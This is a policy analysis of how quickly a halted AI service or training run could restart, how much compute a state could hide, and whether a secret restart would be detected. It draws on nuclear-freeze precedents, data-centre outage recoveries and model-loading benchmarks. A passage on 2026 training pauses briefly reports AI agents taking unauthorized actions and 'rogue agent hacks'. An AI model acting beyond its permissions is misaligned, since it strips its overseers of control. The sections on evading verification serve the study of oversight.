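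The attacks probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, but they also made any estimate of it much less certain. If Iran can reach its uranium enriched to 60 percent and has one hidden cascade of advanced centrifuges, it could have enough for a bomb within weeks. If the uranium is buried and the centrifuges are wrecked, it would need far longer. An inspector with access could narrow this range considerably, but by November 2026 the IAEA had not seen Iran's stock for 17 months, although it aims to check every month. Murphy reports that the agency's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

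### How much the treatment of equipment mattered

The table counts from the public announcement to the first renewed operation, which may be well short of full output.

| Halted plant | Condition of the equipment | Who was watching | Announced | Running again | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon reactor, frozen in 1994 | Intact, under seal | Resident inspectors, until 31 December 2002 | 12 December 2002 | Late February 2003 | 11 weeks |
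| Isfahan conversion plant, suspended in 2004 | Intact, under seal | IAEA inspectors | 1 August 2005 | 8 August 2005 | 1 week |
| Natanz pilot plant, suspended in 2003 | Centrifuges kept, under seal | IAEA inspectors | 3 January 2006 | 11 February 2006, with one centrifuge | 39 days |
| Fordow, halted under the 2015 deal | Centrifuges in place, without uranium | IAEA inspectors | 5 November 2019 | 9 November 2019 | 4 days |
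| Yongbyon reprocessing plant, disabled from 2007 | Some fuel-handling gear disabled | Nobody on site after the expulsion | 14 April 2009 | 25 April 2009, by North Korea's account | 11 days |
| Yongbyon reactor, disabled from 2007 | Cooling tower demolished, fuel-making equipment removed | Satellites only | 2 April 2013 | Late August 2013 | 5 months |

Intact plants restarted within three months, and the only restart that took longer was at a reactor that had lost some of its equipment. That fits the idea behind disablement, but the evidence for it is weak. Restart times also varied widely among the intact plants, depending on the work each one needed. The Yongbyon reactor had to be loaded with thousands of new fuel rods, while the centrifuges at Fordow were ready for gas. An AI company with its weights on disk and its chips in their racks is more like Fordow.

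The restart times of the disabled plants are harder to interpret. Eleven days is a short time to restart a reprocessing plant that experts had set out to disable, but North Korea had begun restoring the site the previous autumn. The reactor took five months to restart if counted from the 2013 announcement, or more than four years if counted from April 2009, when North Korea first said that it would reactivate everything. Hecker's range of six to 18 months lies between the two. The restart was not a fair test of that range, because nothing suggests that North Korea was hurrying to restart the reactor after 2009. By 2010 it had a new uranium enrichment plant, which gave it another route to a bomb.

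### Prompt detection and slow responses

In all six cases, the IAEA or foreign governments knew of the restart immediately or within weeks, usually because the government restarting its programme had told them, but the response was much slower.

North Korea removed the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon in December 2002, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council in February 2003. The council imposed its first sanctions in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test. The sanctions came nearly four years after the seals were removed, while North Korea had needed about six months to reprocess the stored fuel rods.

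The response to Iran was somewhat faster. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, six months after the restart at Isfahan, and the council imposed sanctions that December. Iran kept enriching uranium and adding centrifuges in the years before the 2015 deal. The sanctions probably helped to bring about that deal, which lengthened the breakout time, but only a decade after the restart. The United States and Israel did not use force until almost six years after Iran's breaches of the deal in 2019.

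One reason for the delay is that the responding side had already used its best means of pressure. Oil deliveries to North Korea had stopped before it restarted anything, and Washington had reimposed sanctions on Iran before Iran exceeded any cap, so neither government had much left to lose by restarting.

Disagreement among the great powers is another. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia and China voted against, and both have a veto on the Council, so action there is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A party to an AI halt might be better placed, because it could respond to a violation by restarting its own models without anyone else's vote.

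The only prompt response that worked was a concession by the United States, which took North Korea off its terrorism list in October 2008. North Korea then resumed disabling its nuclear facilities, but only for about six months.

The sample is very small, with six restarts by two governments, three of them at one site. It is also biased because it includes only halts that failed, so it cannot show how often a halt fails when the owner keeps the equipment. Both governments faced much stronger opponents, whereas an AI halt might bind states of similar strength. Both also restarted openly, so these cases provide little evidence of how soon inspectors would notice a secret restart. The closest test of that is North Korea's secret enrichment programme. IAEA inspectors were in the country throughout the freeze, but their job was to watch the frozen plants, and they learned of the programme from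 the US government.

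## How fast could a halted AI service run again?

A halted AI service with its hardware still in place could restart faster than Fordow, which took four days and was the quickest of the nuclear plants. If the owner has left the machines on, a first copy of the model could answer questions within about ten minutes, and the full service could return within hours. If the machines are off, a restart after a short stop takes a day or two. Removing network equipment or shipping the chips away would probably lengthen the restart to weeks or months, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of either.

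Power and cooling have to come back first, then the machines, then the network and storage that connect them. Once those work, the servers can all load the model and start their software at the same time, so a thousand servers need not take much longer than one. When a whole site has been powered down, restarting the building and its equipment takes hours, while loading the model adds only minutes.

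### Power, machines and network

AI chips give off too much heat to run without cooling, so a restart needs both power and cooling. In May 2026, overheating caused a power loss in part of a Virginia data centre region run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS restored power to some of the equipment several hours later, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*. Restoring the cooling and bringing the hardware back took 26.5 hours, according to a summary of AWS's status updates in IsDown's *Increased Error Rate and Latency* (2026). Cooling and the staged return of machines therefore probably took more of that time than restoring power did.

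Other sites recovered at a similar pace. LRZ, a supercomputing centre near Munich, had to shut down on 16 October 2025. According to its log, *Shut-Down of HPC systems due to power-supply issues!* (2025), one supercomputer was running again that evening, but the AI systems took about 29 hours, and a few individual machines still needed attention after that. In March 2026, the cloud company Nebius stopped every machine with H200 chips in one cluster for urgent power work. According to Nebius' *Urgent Maintenance* (2026), the shutdown lasted 19 hours instead of the expected 15, with both figures including the repair itself.

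A planned shutdown is a better comparison for a halt, because staff can prepare for both the shutdown and the restart. Harvard's research computing group carries one out every year at a shared data centre in Holyoke, Massachusetts. According to FAS Research Computing's *2025 MGHPCC power downtime June 2-4, 2025* (2025), staff began the shutdown on Monday morning, left the site without power on Tuesday, and began powering up on Wednesday after some maintenance. Full service returned by the deadline of nine on Thursday morning, so the power-up took less than a day, except for a group of machines that stayed off longer while staff replaced a cooling unit. The next year's work took three and a half days in total, according to FAS Research Computing's *MGHPCC power work* (2026).

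Once machines have power, they still have to start and pass their tests, and their hardware or software can fail. Institute of Science Tokyo's *Emergency Maintainance of Compute Nodes* (2026) describes a driver update during summer maintenance that later put the chips in several machines into an error state. Staff restored the old driver and rebooted the machines one after another, which took less than four hours. After a year's halt, an owner would have a year of driver updates to install, and a bad one could affect every machine at once.

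The best evidence on how long the network would take to restore is an outage at OpenAI. On the night of 9 June 2025, a routine operating system update cut many of the company's chip servers off from the network. At the peak, about 35 percent of requests to ChatGPT failed. According to OpenAI's incident report, engineers wiped and reinstalled the affected machines and had nearly recovered after eight and a half hours, but needed another seven to finish. The outage lasted longer because they had no emergency tool for restoring the connections quickly. The equipment stayed in place and engineers started work within minutes, so putting back equipment that inspectors had removed would surely take longer.

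Storage can delay a restart even when the chips are ready. In February 2026 a power failure rebooted 246 chip servers at a data centre run by Lambda, which rents out computing capacity. The servers came back quickly, but the storage system did not. Customers' work failed because it could not reach its files, and some customers had to reboot their virtual machines to see their data again. A model owner who keeps the weights only on central storage would have the same problem.

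A restart after a long halt could take more or less time than these recoveries. In the outages, the equipment had been working hours or days earlier and the staff were on hand, so a restart after a year could be slower. But most of the outages were surprises, whereas a government planning a restart could inspect the machines, order spare parts and rehearse beforehand, much as OpenAI planned regular recovery drills after its outage. A halt that allows routine maintenance would also keep the owner well practised.

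### Copying and loading the weights

Once a server works, it needs the weights. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (another word for weights) and the owner stores each in one byte, half the two bytes assumed earlier. The file is then one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. A server that reads 10 gigabytes a second needs

1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 100 seconds

to load it into chip memory, which is under two minutes. At two bytes per parameter it would need 200 seconds. The simple division is a fair guide, because *Breaking the Ice* (2026) found that loading time rises in direct proportion to the size of the model.

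Measurements on a real model of this scale agree. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) loaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, onto one server with four Nvidia GB300 chips. The compressed file was 805 gigabytes, about half a byte per parameter. Reading it from disk took 117 seconds with the standard loading program (about 7 gigabytes a second) and 73 seconds with a faster one (about 11 gigabytes a second). The standard program wastes much of the time moving tens of thousands of small pieces separately. When the researchers packed the weights into one block and read them into the server's ordinary memory in advance, loading them from there onto the chips took 2.1 seconds.

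Slow storage affects restart time much more than clever software does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) timed two starts of a small model with a 16-gigabyte file. The start took 11 seconds when the file was already in the server's memory and about 18 times as long when it had to be read from storage. The slower start loaded less than a tenth of a gigabyte a second, and at that rate a terabyte would take about three hours.

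The owner of a large service also has to copy the file to many servers. If 1,000 servers each fetch a terabyte from a central store that delivers 50 gigabytes a second in total, the transfer takes 20,000 seconds, or more than five and a half hours. A relay is much faster. The first server sends the file to a second, those two send it to two more, and after ten rounds 1,024 servers have it. At 100 seconds a round, this takes about 17 minutes.

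Laboratories already do something like this during training, when they repeatedly send updated weights to the machines that try them out. *TENT* (2026) reports updating trillion-parameter models across 256 chips within tens of seconds. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports sending weights from 256 training chips to 128 others in 1.3 seconds. Setting up the connections can take longer than copying the weights. Zhu and colleagues measured 10 to 110 seconds of setup with the usual method, though their own method needs about a hundredth of a second. An owner who had left the weights on each server's own disk could skip the distribution.

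### Starting the software and letting users in

After a server loads the weights into chip memory, the serving program must still compile the model, which means translating it into code that suits the chip, and then run a trial to see how much memory remains for users' requests before it can answer any. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) timed these stages for a model with seven billion parameters. The whole start took 74 seconds, including only seven to load the weights and 24 to compile the model. Across six small models, loading took 5 to 11 percent of the total time.

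For a frontier model, loading takes up a much larger share of the start time. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *InstantInfer*, measured starts of around 50 seconds for models under 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those near 70 billion and 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. In one start of a model with 235 billion parameters, loading took 162 of 236 seconds. Their software, which runs more of the stages at once, was up to seven times as fast as the standard programs. Five minutes is therefore a reasonable estimate for starting one copy of a large model on ordinary software, and an owner who had prepared for a restart could restart it faster.

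Starting many machines together causes delays that a test on one server does not show. Nvidia's technical report on its own model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), describes a reinforcement learning job (training by trial and error) that ran on more than 1,000 chips and took about 49 minutes to start from cold. Nearly 39 of those minutes went mostly to compiling, because every machine compiled the same code separately. Saving and reusing the compiled code cut that part to 24 seconds. Some machines also stalled for more than 12 minutes because all of them tried to read the same 44-gigabyte software package at once.

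A halt agreement that covers only the weights would leave the compiled code in place. Deleting that code too would gain little, because the owner would lose perhaps 40 minutes and have new copies of it after the first restart.

Resuming a training run is about as quick as resuming a service. The largest study, *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025), analysed a week of job starts on one cluster at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Jobs on more than 100 chips typically took six or seven minutes to begin training, and the slowest took 15 or more. The researchers also timed each stage of starting a run on 11,520 chips. It took about four and a half minutes in total, and more than two-thirds of that was spent loading the model's saved state. A run on images as well as text took 16 minutes to start on far fewer machines, because it had more to load.

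These restarts are common. One job on 4,864 chips went through 26 full starts in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. The owner also doesn't need the same chips as before. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes a format for saved training runs that lets engineers resume on a different number of chips, so a state that had given up some of its hardware could continue with the rest.

The final step is letting users in, which operators do gradually because a queue of waiting requests slows down a server that has only just started. In tests with up to 64 requests at once, Yuan and colleagues found that each extra request in the initial burst added about 0.27 seconds to the wait for an answer. Full service can come hours after the first answer. In OpenAI's outage, the main models were available to outside developers after about ten hours, but the whole service for developers took nearly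 13.

### The least hardware that can hold a frontier model

One server can run a copy of a very large model. Each GB300 chip has about 298 gigabytes of memory, according to *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, so a four-chip server has about 1,190. The one-terabyte model in the example fits, with about 190 gigabytes left for the text the model is working on. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed 868 gigabytes in the test by Zhu and colleagues, slightly more than its file on disk, because each chip keeps its own copy of some parts.

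A single server with weaker chips can also run a large model. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on one server with eight H20 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. The largest open model that Zhu and colleagues list, Kimi-K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It would need at least five GB300 chips, in two servers, at half a byte per parameter, or ten chips, in three servers, at one byte per parameter.

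The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their best models, which may need more chips. A model with five trillion parameters at one byte each would still fit on 17 such chips, less than a quarter of a standard 72-chip rack. One copy could serve a ministry or a small research group, though not millions of customers. The copy's restart time would hardly depend on the size of the data centre it came from.

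### Bringing back a withdrawn model

OpenAI's quick return of GPT-4o was probably not a restart of a retired model, though it looks like one. On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and the next day Altman promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers (Willison, 2025). They had it again over the weekend, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025). By 12 August it was a standard option for all paying users, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported, and several other old models were back as well.

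GPT-4o's general return came five days after its withdrawal, and OpenAI changed its mind after only one. However, Altman said in another statement, which Willison recorded on 8 August, that GPT-5 was taking longer than planned to reach everyone. Customers who were still waiting for it presumably still had GPT-4o, so some servers must have been running the old model all along. OpenAI may have done little more than put it back on a menu and give it more machines. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly customers can press a company to reverse a shutdown than of how quickly a halted service could run again. In a halt, many more people would apply that pressure, since they would have no newer model to use instead.

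### The training pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 lasted much longer than any technical restart. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold on 18 August. Smaller training runs, tests and work on customer products continued.

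Anthropic's pause was similar in scope. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the company stopped using its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) on unreleased models for several weeks. It had resumed most reinforcement learning by the time it disclosed the pause, but some environments stayed off until employees had checked them by hand or improved the monitoring.

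The companies spent their weeks-long pauses on new safeguards. Restarting the machines would not have taken that long, since ByteDance could restart a large run in minutes. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments and added monitoring, which increased the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20 percent. On the same number of chips, those parts would run at about five-sixths of their former speed, so even a company that has restarted may operate below its former scale for a while. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its old job.

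A state that restarts because an agreement has collapsed might skip all of this. The pauses therefore show how long a careful company takes to restart, but they are little evidence of how fast a government in a hurry could do it. They also don't show how long a restart would take after a long shutdown, because the chips kept running and the staff stayed at work.

No outsider verified these pauses as they happened, either. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a laboratory's pause is sincere, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needs predictable, verifiable slowdowns. OpenAI's new rules may make it better at restarting. Staff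 must pause a run at once if they cannot dismiss a safety alert within 30 minutes, so stopping and resuming could become routine.

### Restart times in four conditions

We can only roughly estimate restart times for the conditions that nobody has measured. Suppose inspectors have removed the network switches and cables from a data centre with 100,000 chips in 25,000 servers. Each chip needs at least one cable. If a technician can connect and test a cable in three minutes, 100,000 cables take 5,000 hours of work, or 50 hours each for a crew of 100. Large networks have two or three layers of switches, each with roughly 100,000 cables, so the crew would need up to three weeks.

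That assumes the equipment is in a warehouse nearby and the crew is available. If the staff have taken other jobs, the owner first has to rehire them or train replacements, which could plausibly add two months. Lambda's 246 servers depended on four central switches. Removing only the central switches would save inspectors a lot of work, but would also make the damage easier to undo.

Chips that have been shipped away take longer to bring back into service. The same 100,000 chips fill about 1,400 racks. A team that installs and tests 50 racks a day would need four weeks, and a team that does 20 a day would need ten. Transport might add a week by air or five by sea, for a total of five to 15 weeks. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took four months, which is consistent with this range because here the building already exists.

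| Condition | First copy running | Full service | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines on, weights on their disks | 5–10 minutes | 1–6 hours | About 5 minutes measured for models above 400 billion parameters; full service inferred from starts on 1,000 or more chips |
| Machines off for a few days | A few hours | 1–2 days | Full service measured at LRZ and AWS, and in under a day at Harvard; first copy inferred |
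| Machines off for a year | 1–2 days | 3 days to 2 weeks | Inferred |
| Network equipment removed and staff dispersed | 1–3 days | 3 weeks to 3 months | Inferred |
| Chips shipped elsewhere, then returned | 1–2 weeks | 5–15 weeks | Inferred |

The estimate for a year without power depends mainly on how many machines fail to start. If 2 percent of the 25,000 servers are faulty, the owner has 500 to repair, but the rest can work in the meantime. Under an agreement that defines a restart as reaching 90 percent of former scale, those repairs would not add to the restart time. The longer end of the range allows for faults in shared equipment, such as pumps or storage systems, which could delay the whole restart.

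Removing the network delays a full service by weeks, but it delays the first running copy of the model by only days. A model that fits on one server uses that server's internal connections, and someone can bring the weights to it on a portable drive. A large training run needs the network because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually. Removing network switches is therefore much more effective at enforcing a halt on training than at stopping a state from running a model it already has.

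The figures for shipped chips apply only if whoever holds the chips returns them. If a rival or neutral country refuses, the owner has to find other chips, and the restart time depends on how many it has hidden or can buy or build.

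## What would a rival gain by restarting in secret?

A state that secretly restarted an old AI model would quickly regain a useful tool, especially for hacking. It would make slow progress towards a better model, because it would have to rely on the few chips that inspectors had missed. On current estimates, it would need about a year to make the progress that a leading laboratory made in a month before the halt. The possible gain grows if countries keep building chips during the halt, because a state that broke the agreement later might do research much faster.

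### Old work, faster research and a new model

The most immediate gain is the use of the old model. After an open restart, a company can sell access to it, and a government can use it to process documents, analyse intelligence and search for weaknesses in a rival's software. These benefits grow roughly in proportion to how many chips run the model and for how many days.

Hacking is probably the most valuable of these uses for a rival acting in secret. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the leading models are starting to provide a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. The AI company XBow found more software flaws last year than any human on a leaderboard for people who report flaws for rewards. In an essay on competition with China, Anthropic writes that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to hack governments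 and companies, censor speech and strengthen the armed forces.

A hacking unit doesn't need a large data centre. If one copy of a model takes 16 chips, 1,000 chips can run 62 copies continuously, which is plenty for a small team. Each day of use might be more useful than before the halt, because the other side's defenders would no longer have a similar model to help them find and repair the flaws the hackers exploit.

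A restarted model can also speed up research, including military research. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI has sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. A state that alone had such help for a month could in principle do ten months' work on finding its rival's submarines. But it would still have to build the sensors and test them at sea, which takes time and is hard to hide. AI research has fewer such obstacles, and its gains may compound because each improvement can speed up the search for the next.

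For a breakout, a trailing state would still need to train a successor model that beats the best model its rival has in storage. It would first need many experiments to find out what to train, and those would use most of its compute. The final training run could be short. With 500,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second as in the earlier example, a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would take less than six hours, though DeepSeek-R1 is already an old model.

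### What secrecy rules out

A secret project cannot serve the public, so its operators earn almost no income from customers and learn nothing from how millions of people use the model. They also have to keep the number of chips small, because a large data centre can be detected by its size and electricity demand.

A secret project has no customers to serve, so it can use more of its chips for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an illustrative company that uses 66 percent of its compute to make its models stronger when nobody restricts it. A secret project could use nearly all of its compute this way, but that would give it only about one and a half times as much research compute as the company would get from the same number of chips. That is far too little to make up for having few chips.

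### How much compute could a state hide?

The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July plan to delay superintelligence. Before the agreement starts, the United States and China would try to find every existing AI chip. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes how. Most chips are in data centres that use as much power as whole power plants produce, so they are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of chip designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC. The post says that this would leave 1.5 percent of existing chips hidden.

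The project's median estimate for China is lower, at about 0.5 percent of the world's AI compute. This is what a competent Chinese effort could divert if it began a year before the agreement and avoided giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The project gives an 80 percent chance that the figure lies between 0.1 and 1.4 percent, so the blog post's 1.5 percent is close to a worst case. The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The team thinks a secret American project could hide a similar share, but has studied that case less closely.

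Even half a percent of the world's compute would be a lot of hardware. The project counts compute in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its scenario puts the world total at about 200 million at the start of 2029, so half a percent would be about a million. One branch of the scenario, in which China cheats, assumes about 500,000.

These figures are informed guesses. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of suggestions for further research, says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

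Chip smuggling is some evidence that tracing chips would be harder than the plan assumes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute and exceeds the entire secret stock in the cheating branch of *AI 2040*. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, less than half the median. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that restricted chips were still reaching China in 2026, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

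Nvidia's customer records could lead investigators to the wrong country for smuggled chips. But the smugglers were hiding the chips from US export officials, which is easier than hiding them from inspectors inside China. Many of the chips probably run in ordinary Chinese data centres, where inspectors would find them. So although the smuggling figures show large gaps in the records, they don't show that China could hide 660,000 chips from inspectors during a halt.

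### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

The value of a month's secret work depends on how much progress a month normally brings. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. A five-point gain would have taken about four months at the earlier rate. By 17 November, Epoch had found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2.

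AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, now do part of the research behind this progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of 18 November 2026 estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks in writing code that serves models.

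Doubling the share of tasks that agents complete does not double the speed of research, because people still have to choose the tasks, check the results and do the work that agents cannot. The agents also need chips. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A secret project would have to divide its small stock of chips between running agents and running the experiments they propose.

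China trails the United States by less in models than in chips. Anthropic's essay says that Chinese laboratories have much less compute but are "not far behind" on model intelligence. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in presenting them as a close threat, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind. A six-month gap, as in Gan's scenario, is about seven points on Epoch's index.

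### What a month of secret work is worth

Converting secret work into ordinary progress requires a rule for how research speed depends on compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute would produce about a fivefold speedup in an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI makes better AI at an increasing pace. This makes speed proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.7.

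Suppose the same rule holds for smaller amounts of compute and for ordinary research. The AI Futures Project expects a secret project to have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the agreement. Its research would then be slower by a factor of

30^0.7 ≈ 11

At this speed, a month of secret work produces a little under three days of ordinary progress, or about a tenth of a point on Epoch's index. Making up a six-month lag would take five and a half years.

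The same calculation gives a result close to the AI Futures Project's own. The project expects that, without an agreement, superintelligence would arrive about a year after the date its pause begins. At an eleventh of the speed, that year of work would take 11 years. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project calculated a secret effort would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The similar results suggest the arithmetic is right, but both rely on the same estimate of how much compute matters.

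Forethought puts China's share of the world's compute before the agreement at 8 percent, 16 times the 0.5 percent it might hide. By the same rule, China could do research about seven times as fast if it restarted openly with all its compute, but a secret restart would avoid an immediate response.

The table compares assumptions about how much ten times the compute would speed up research. The last column applies each assumption to a hundredfold increase in compute, which matters for a long halt.

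| Speed-up from 10 times the compute | Ordinary progress from a month's work with 1/30 of the compute | Speed-up from 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 11 days | 4 times |
| 5 times | 3 days | 25 times |
| 10 times | 1 day | 100 times |

The less research depends on compute, the more dangerous a small secret project is and the less a growing stock of chips matters. An assessment of both dangers should therefore use the same row for each.

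Compounding could shorten a secret project considerably, though it would help little at first. Suppose, for illustration, that better tools make the project's research 5 percent faster each month. In its first year, the project would make progress that ordinarily takes about six weeks, instead of five. But it would make up a six-month lag in about 30 months instead of 66. Compounding would therefore make little difference during a halt of a few months, but it might make a considerable difference over several years.

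A much more efficient way of training AI could make all these estimates wrong. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one reader argued that researchers would probably find a method that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on scale, so small projects would benefit little from it. The AI Futures Project thinks such sudden advances are rare. The past supports that view, but a few years of slower official research would not prevent a small group from looking for such an advance.

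Published research would also help a rival that restarted in secret. The plan requires laboratories to publish their algorithms, and a member of the team estimates that secret projects could then use about 38 percent of all progress made under the agreement. The estimate falls to about 7 percent under the strictest secrecy the team considered. If a halt stopped all research, a cheater would have nothing new to copy but could still use everything laboratories had already published.

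In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a secret project less than a 10 percent chance of success and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. One reader objected that China's aim could be to slow America, so China might sign the agreement and cheat even with poor odds of winning. That aim gives a trailing state a good reason to sign but a weaker reason to cheat, because if the United States discovered the project and resumed its own work, China would lose the slowdown it wanted.

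### Does the gain grow during a long halt?

A *compute overhang* is computing capacity that builds up during a halt and would make progress faster if the halt ended. Forethought compares it to dry tinder in criticising the AI Futures Project's plan, which pauses most software progress around 2030 but lets countries keep building data centres. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly a hundredfold in total. If each tenfold increase makes progress five times as fast, a hundredfold increase makes it 5 × 5, or 25, times as fast.

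By 2040 compute would grow roughly another hundredfold, for a total speed-up of about 600 times. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040. Forethought adds that software advances would also accumulate. Companies could study new algorithms but would need permission to use the dangerous ones, so a cheater could use years' worth of forbidden techniques almost at once.

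The assumption about compute growth depends most on the type of halt. The AI Futures Project wants more chips partly because they let developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models whose reasoning people can read. A halt on running and training all models would remove most of the reason to buy chips. If the stock of chips only doubled each year for three years, it would grow eightfold and the speed-up would be about fourfold. If the stock stayed the same, there would be no hardware speed-up.

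The fivefold rule is also doubtful over such a large range. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a tenth of the year's work, about 36 days, consists of steps that extra chips cannot shorten. If the rest goes 25 times as fast, the whole process takes about 50 days instead of two weeks. Even if the rest goes 600 times as fast, the process still takes at least 36 days. That leaves a government very little time to decide how to respond, but much more than a day.

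Forethought's calculation assumes an intelligence explosion that would happen anyway, but nobody knows whether one would. Forethought points out that this uncertainty can make an overhang worse. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, a hundredfold increase in compute might make it possible. Comparing its speed with the speed before the halt would then understate the harm.

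A state would get the 25-fold speed-up by using the declared data centres, which is much harder to do in secret. A state's stock of chips hidden before the agreement would not grow, because under the plan inspectors at the chip factories would make sure that every new chip went to a monitored site. If the world's stock grew a hundredfold while the hidden stock stayed the same, the hidden share would fall from 0.5 percent to 0.005 percent. A secret project would gain from published software but would not get the extra compute.

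A state could still cheat by misusing its declared chips if it deceived the monitors for a while. At 25 times the earlier pace, a week of such work would produce almost six months' worth of progress, enough to close the lag in Gan's scenario. A week of work on a hidden stock of chips would produce less than a day's worth. Forethought worries about the misuse of declared chips, and the AI Futures Project's answer is to threaten to destroy the cheater's data centres.

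A long halt could also change who benefits from a restart. In Forethought's account of the plan, the United States has ten times as much compute as China before the agreement but less than twice as much in 2040. By the fivefold rule, China's research would go from five times slower than America's to about one and a half times slower. If the agreement collapsed and both sides restarted openly, the race would be much closer than before the halt. A fixed stock of chips would preserve the original balance, which the United States might prefer, but it would give China less reason to sign.

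Forethought therefore prefers, for now, to freeze the growth of hardware and let software advance slowly. It argues that governments could easily add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy expensive ones. Forethought accepts the drawback that software, unlike chips, can leak to secret projects. That would make hidden chips more useful while making declared ones less dangerous.

### What decays while the machines are off

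Some of what a restart depends on deteriorates over time, but probably not fast enough to offset rapid growth in compute. Suppose 10 percent of the idle chips fail each year and nobody replaces them. After three years, 73 percent would still work, and research would be about a fifth slower under the fivefold rule. Even losing half the chips would slow research by less than 40 percent. If the stock of chips is not growing, losses of this size would gradually reduce a cheater's potential gain from restarting the declared machines.

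Losing staff could matter more, because much of what researchers know is not written down. Lohn lists the unwritten knowledge of how to train models among the things China may want to steal, along with weights, algorithms and chips. During a long halt, engineers would take other jobs and lose practice. But a secret project would keep its own small team working, so these losses would hurt the honest side more. Stored AI agents could do some of the missing staff's work after a restart, but by OpenAI's figures they would still fail at more than half of even the short research tasks.

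The models' knowledge would also become dated, because it stops at the date of their training. After three years, they would lack information about new software, laws and events unless their users supplied it. This could be a real handicap in hacking, since the rival would have replaced or repaired some of the programs the models had learned about. The rival's stored models would be just as old, though, and a secret project could update its own with a short training run on recent text.

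## Would a restart be detected in time to matter?

A restart at a declared data centre under continuous monitoring would probably set off a warning within hours, although governments might need weeks or months to agree on what the warning meant. A restart at a hidden site could go unnoticed for years, but the site would have few chips, so its owner might need years to gain a decisive lead.

### The four parts of detection delay

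The detection delay is the total time taken by four steps. A violation has to produce a signal, such as a rise in a building's power draw. Someone has to collect the signal, analysts have to work out what caused it, and officials have to agree that the cause was a violation.

A signal can be collected in almost no time, but following it up on site takes longer because an inspector has to travel there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a check that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer trusted servers. The check works almost in real time, and the institute suggests using it as a first warning that triggers a video or on-site inspection.

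Analysing records takes longer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, proposes keeping records that link each computation to a chip and a time. By checking these records, inspectors could discover a short restart after it had ended, but nobody seems to have published how long the checking would take for a large data centre.

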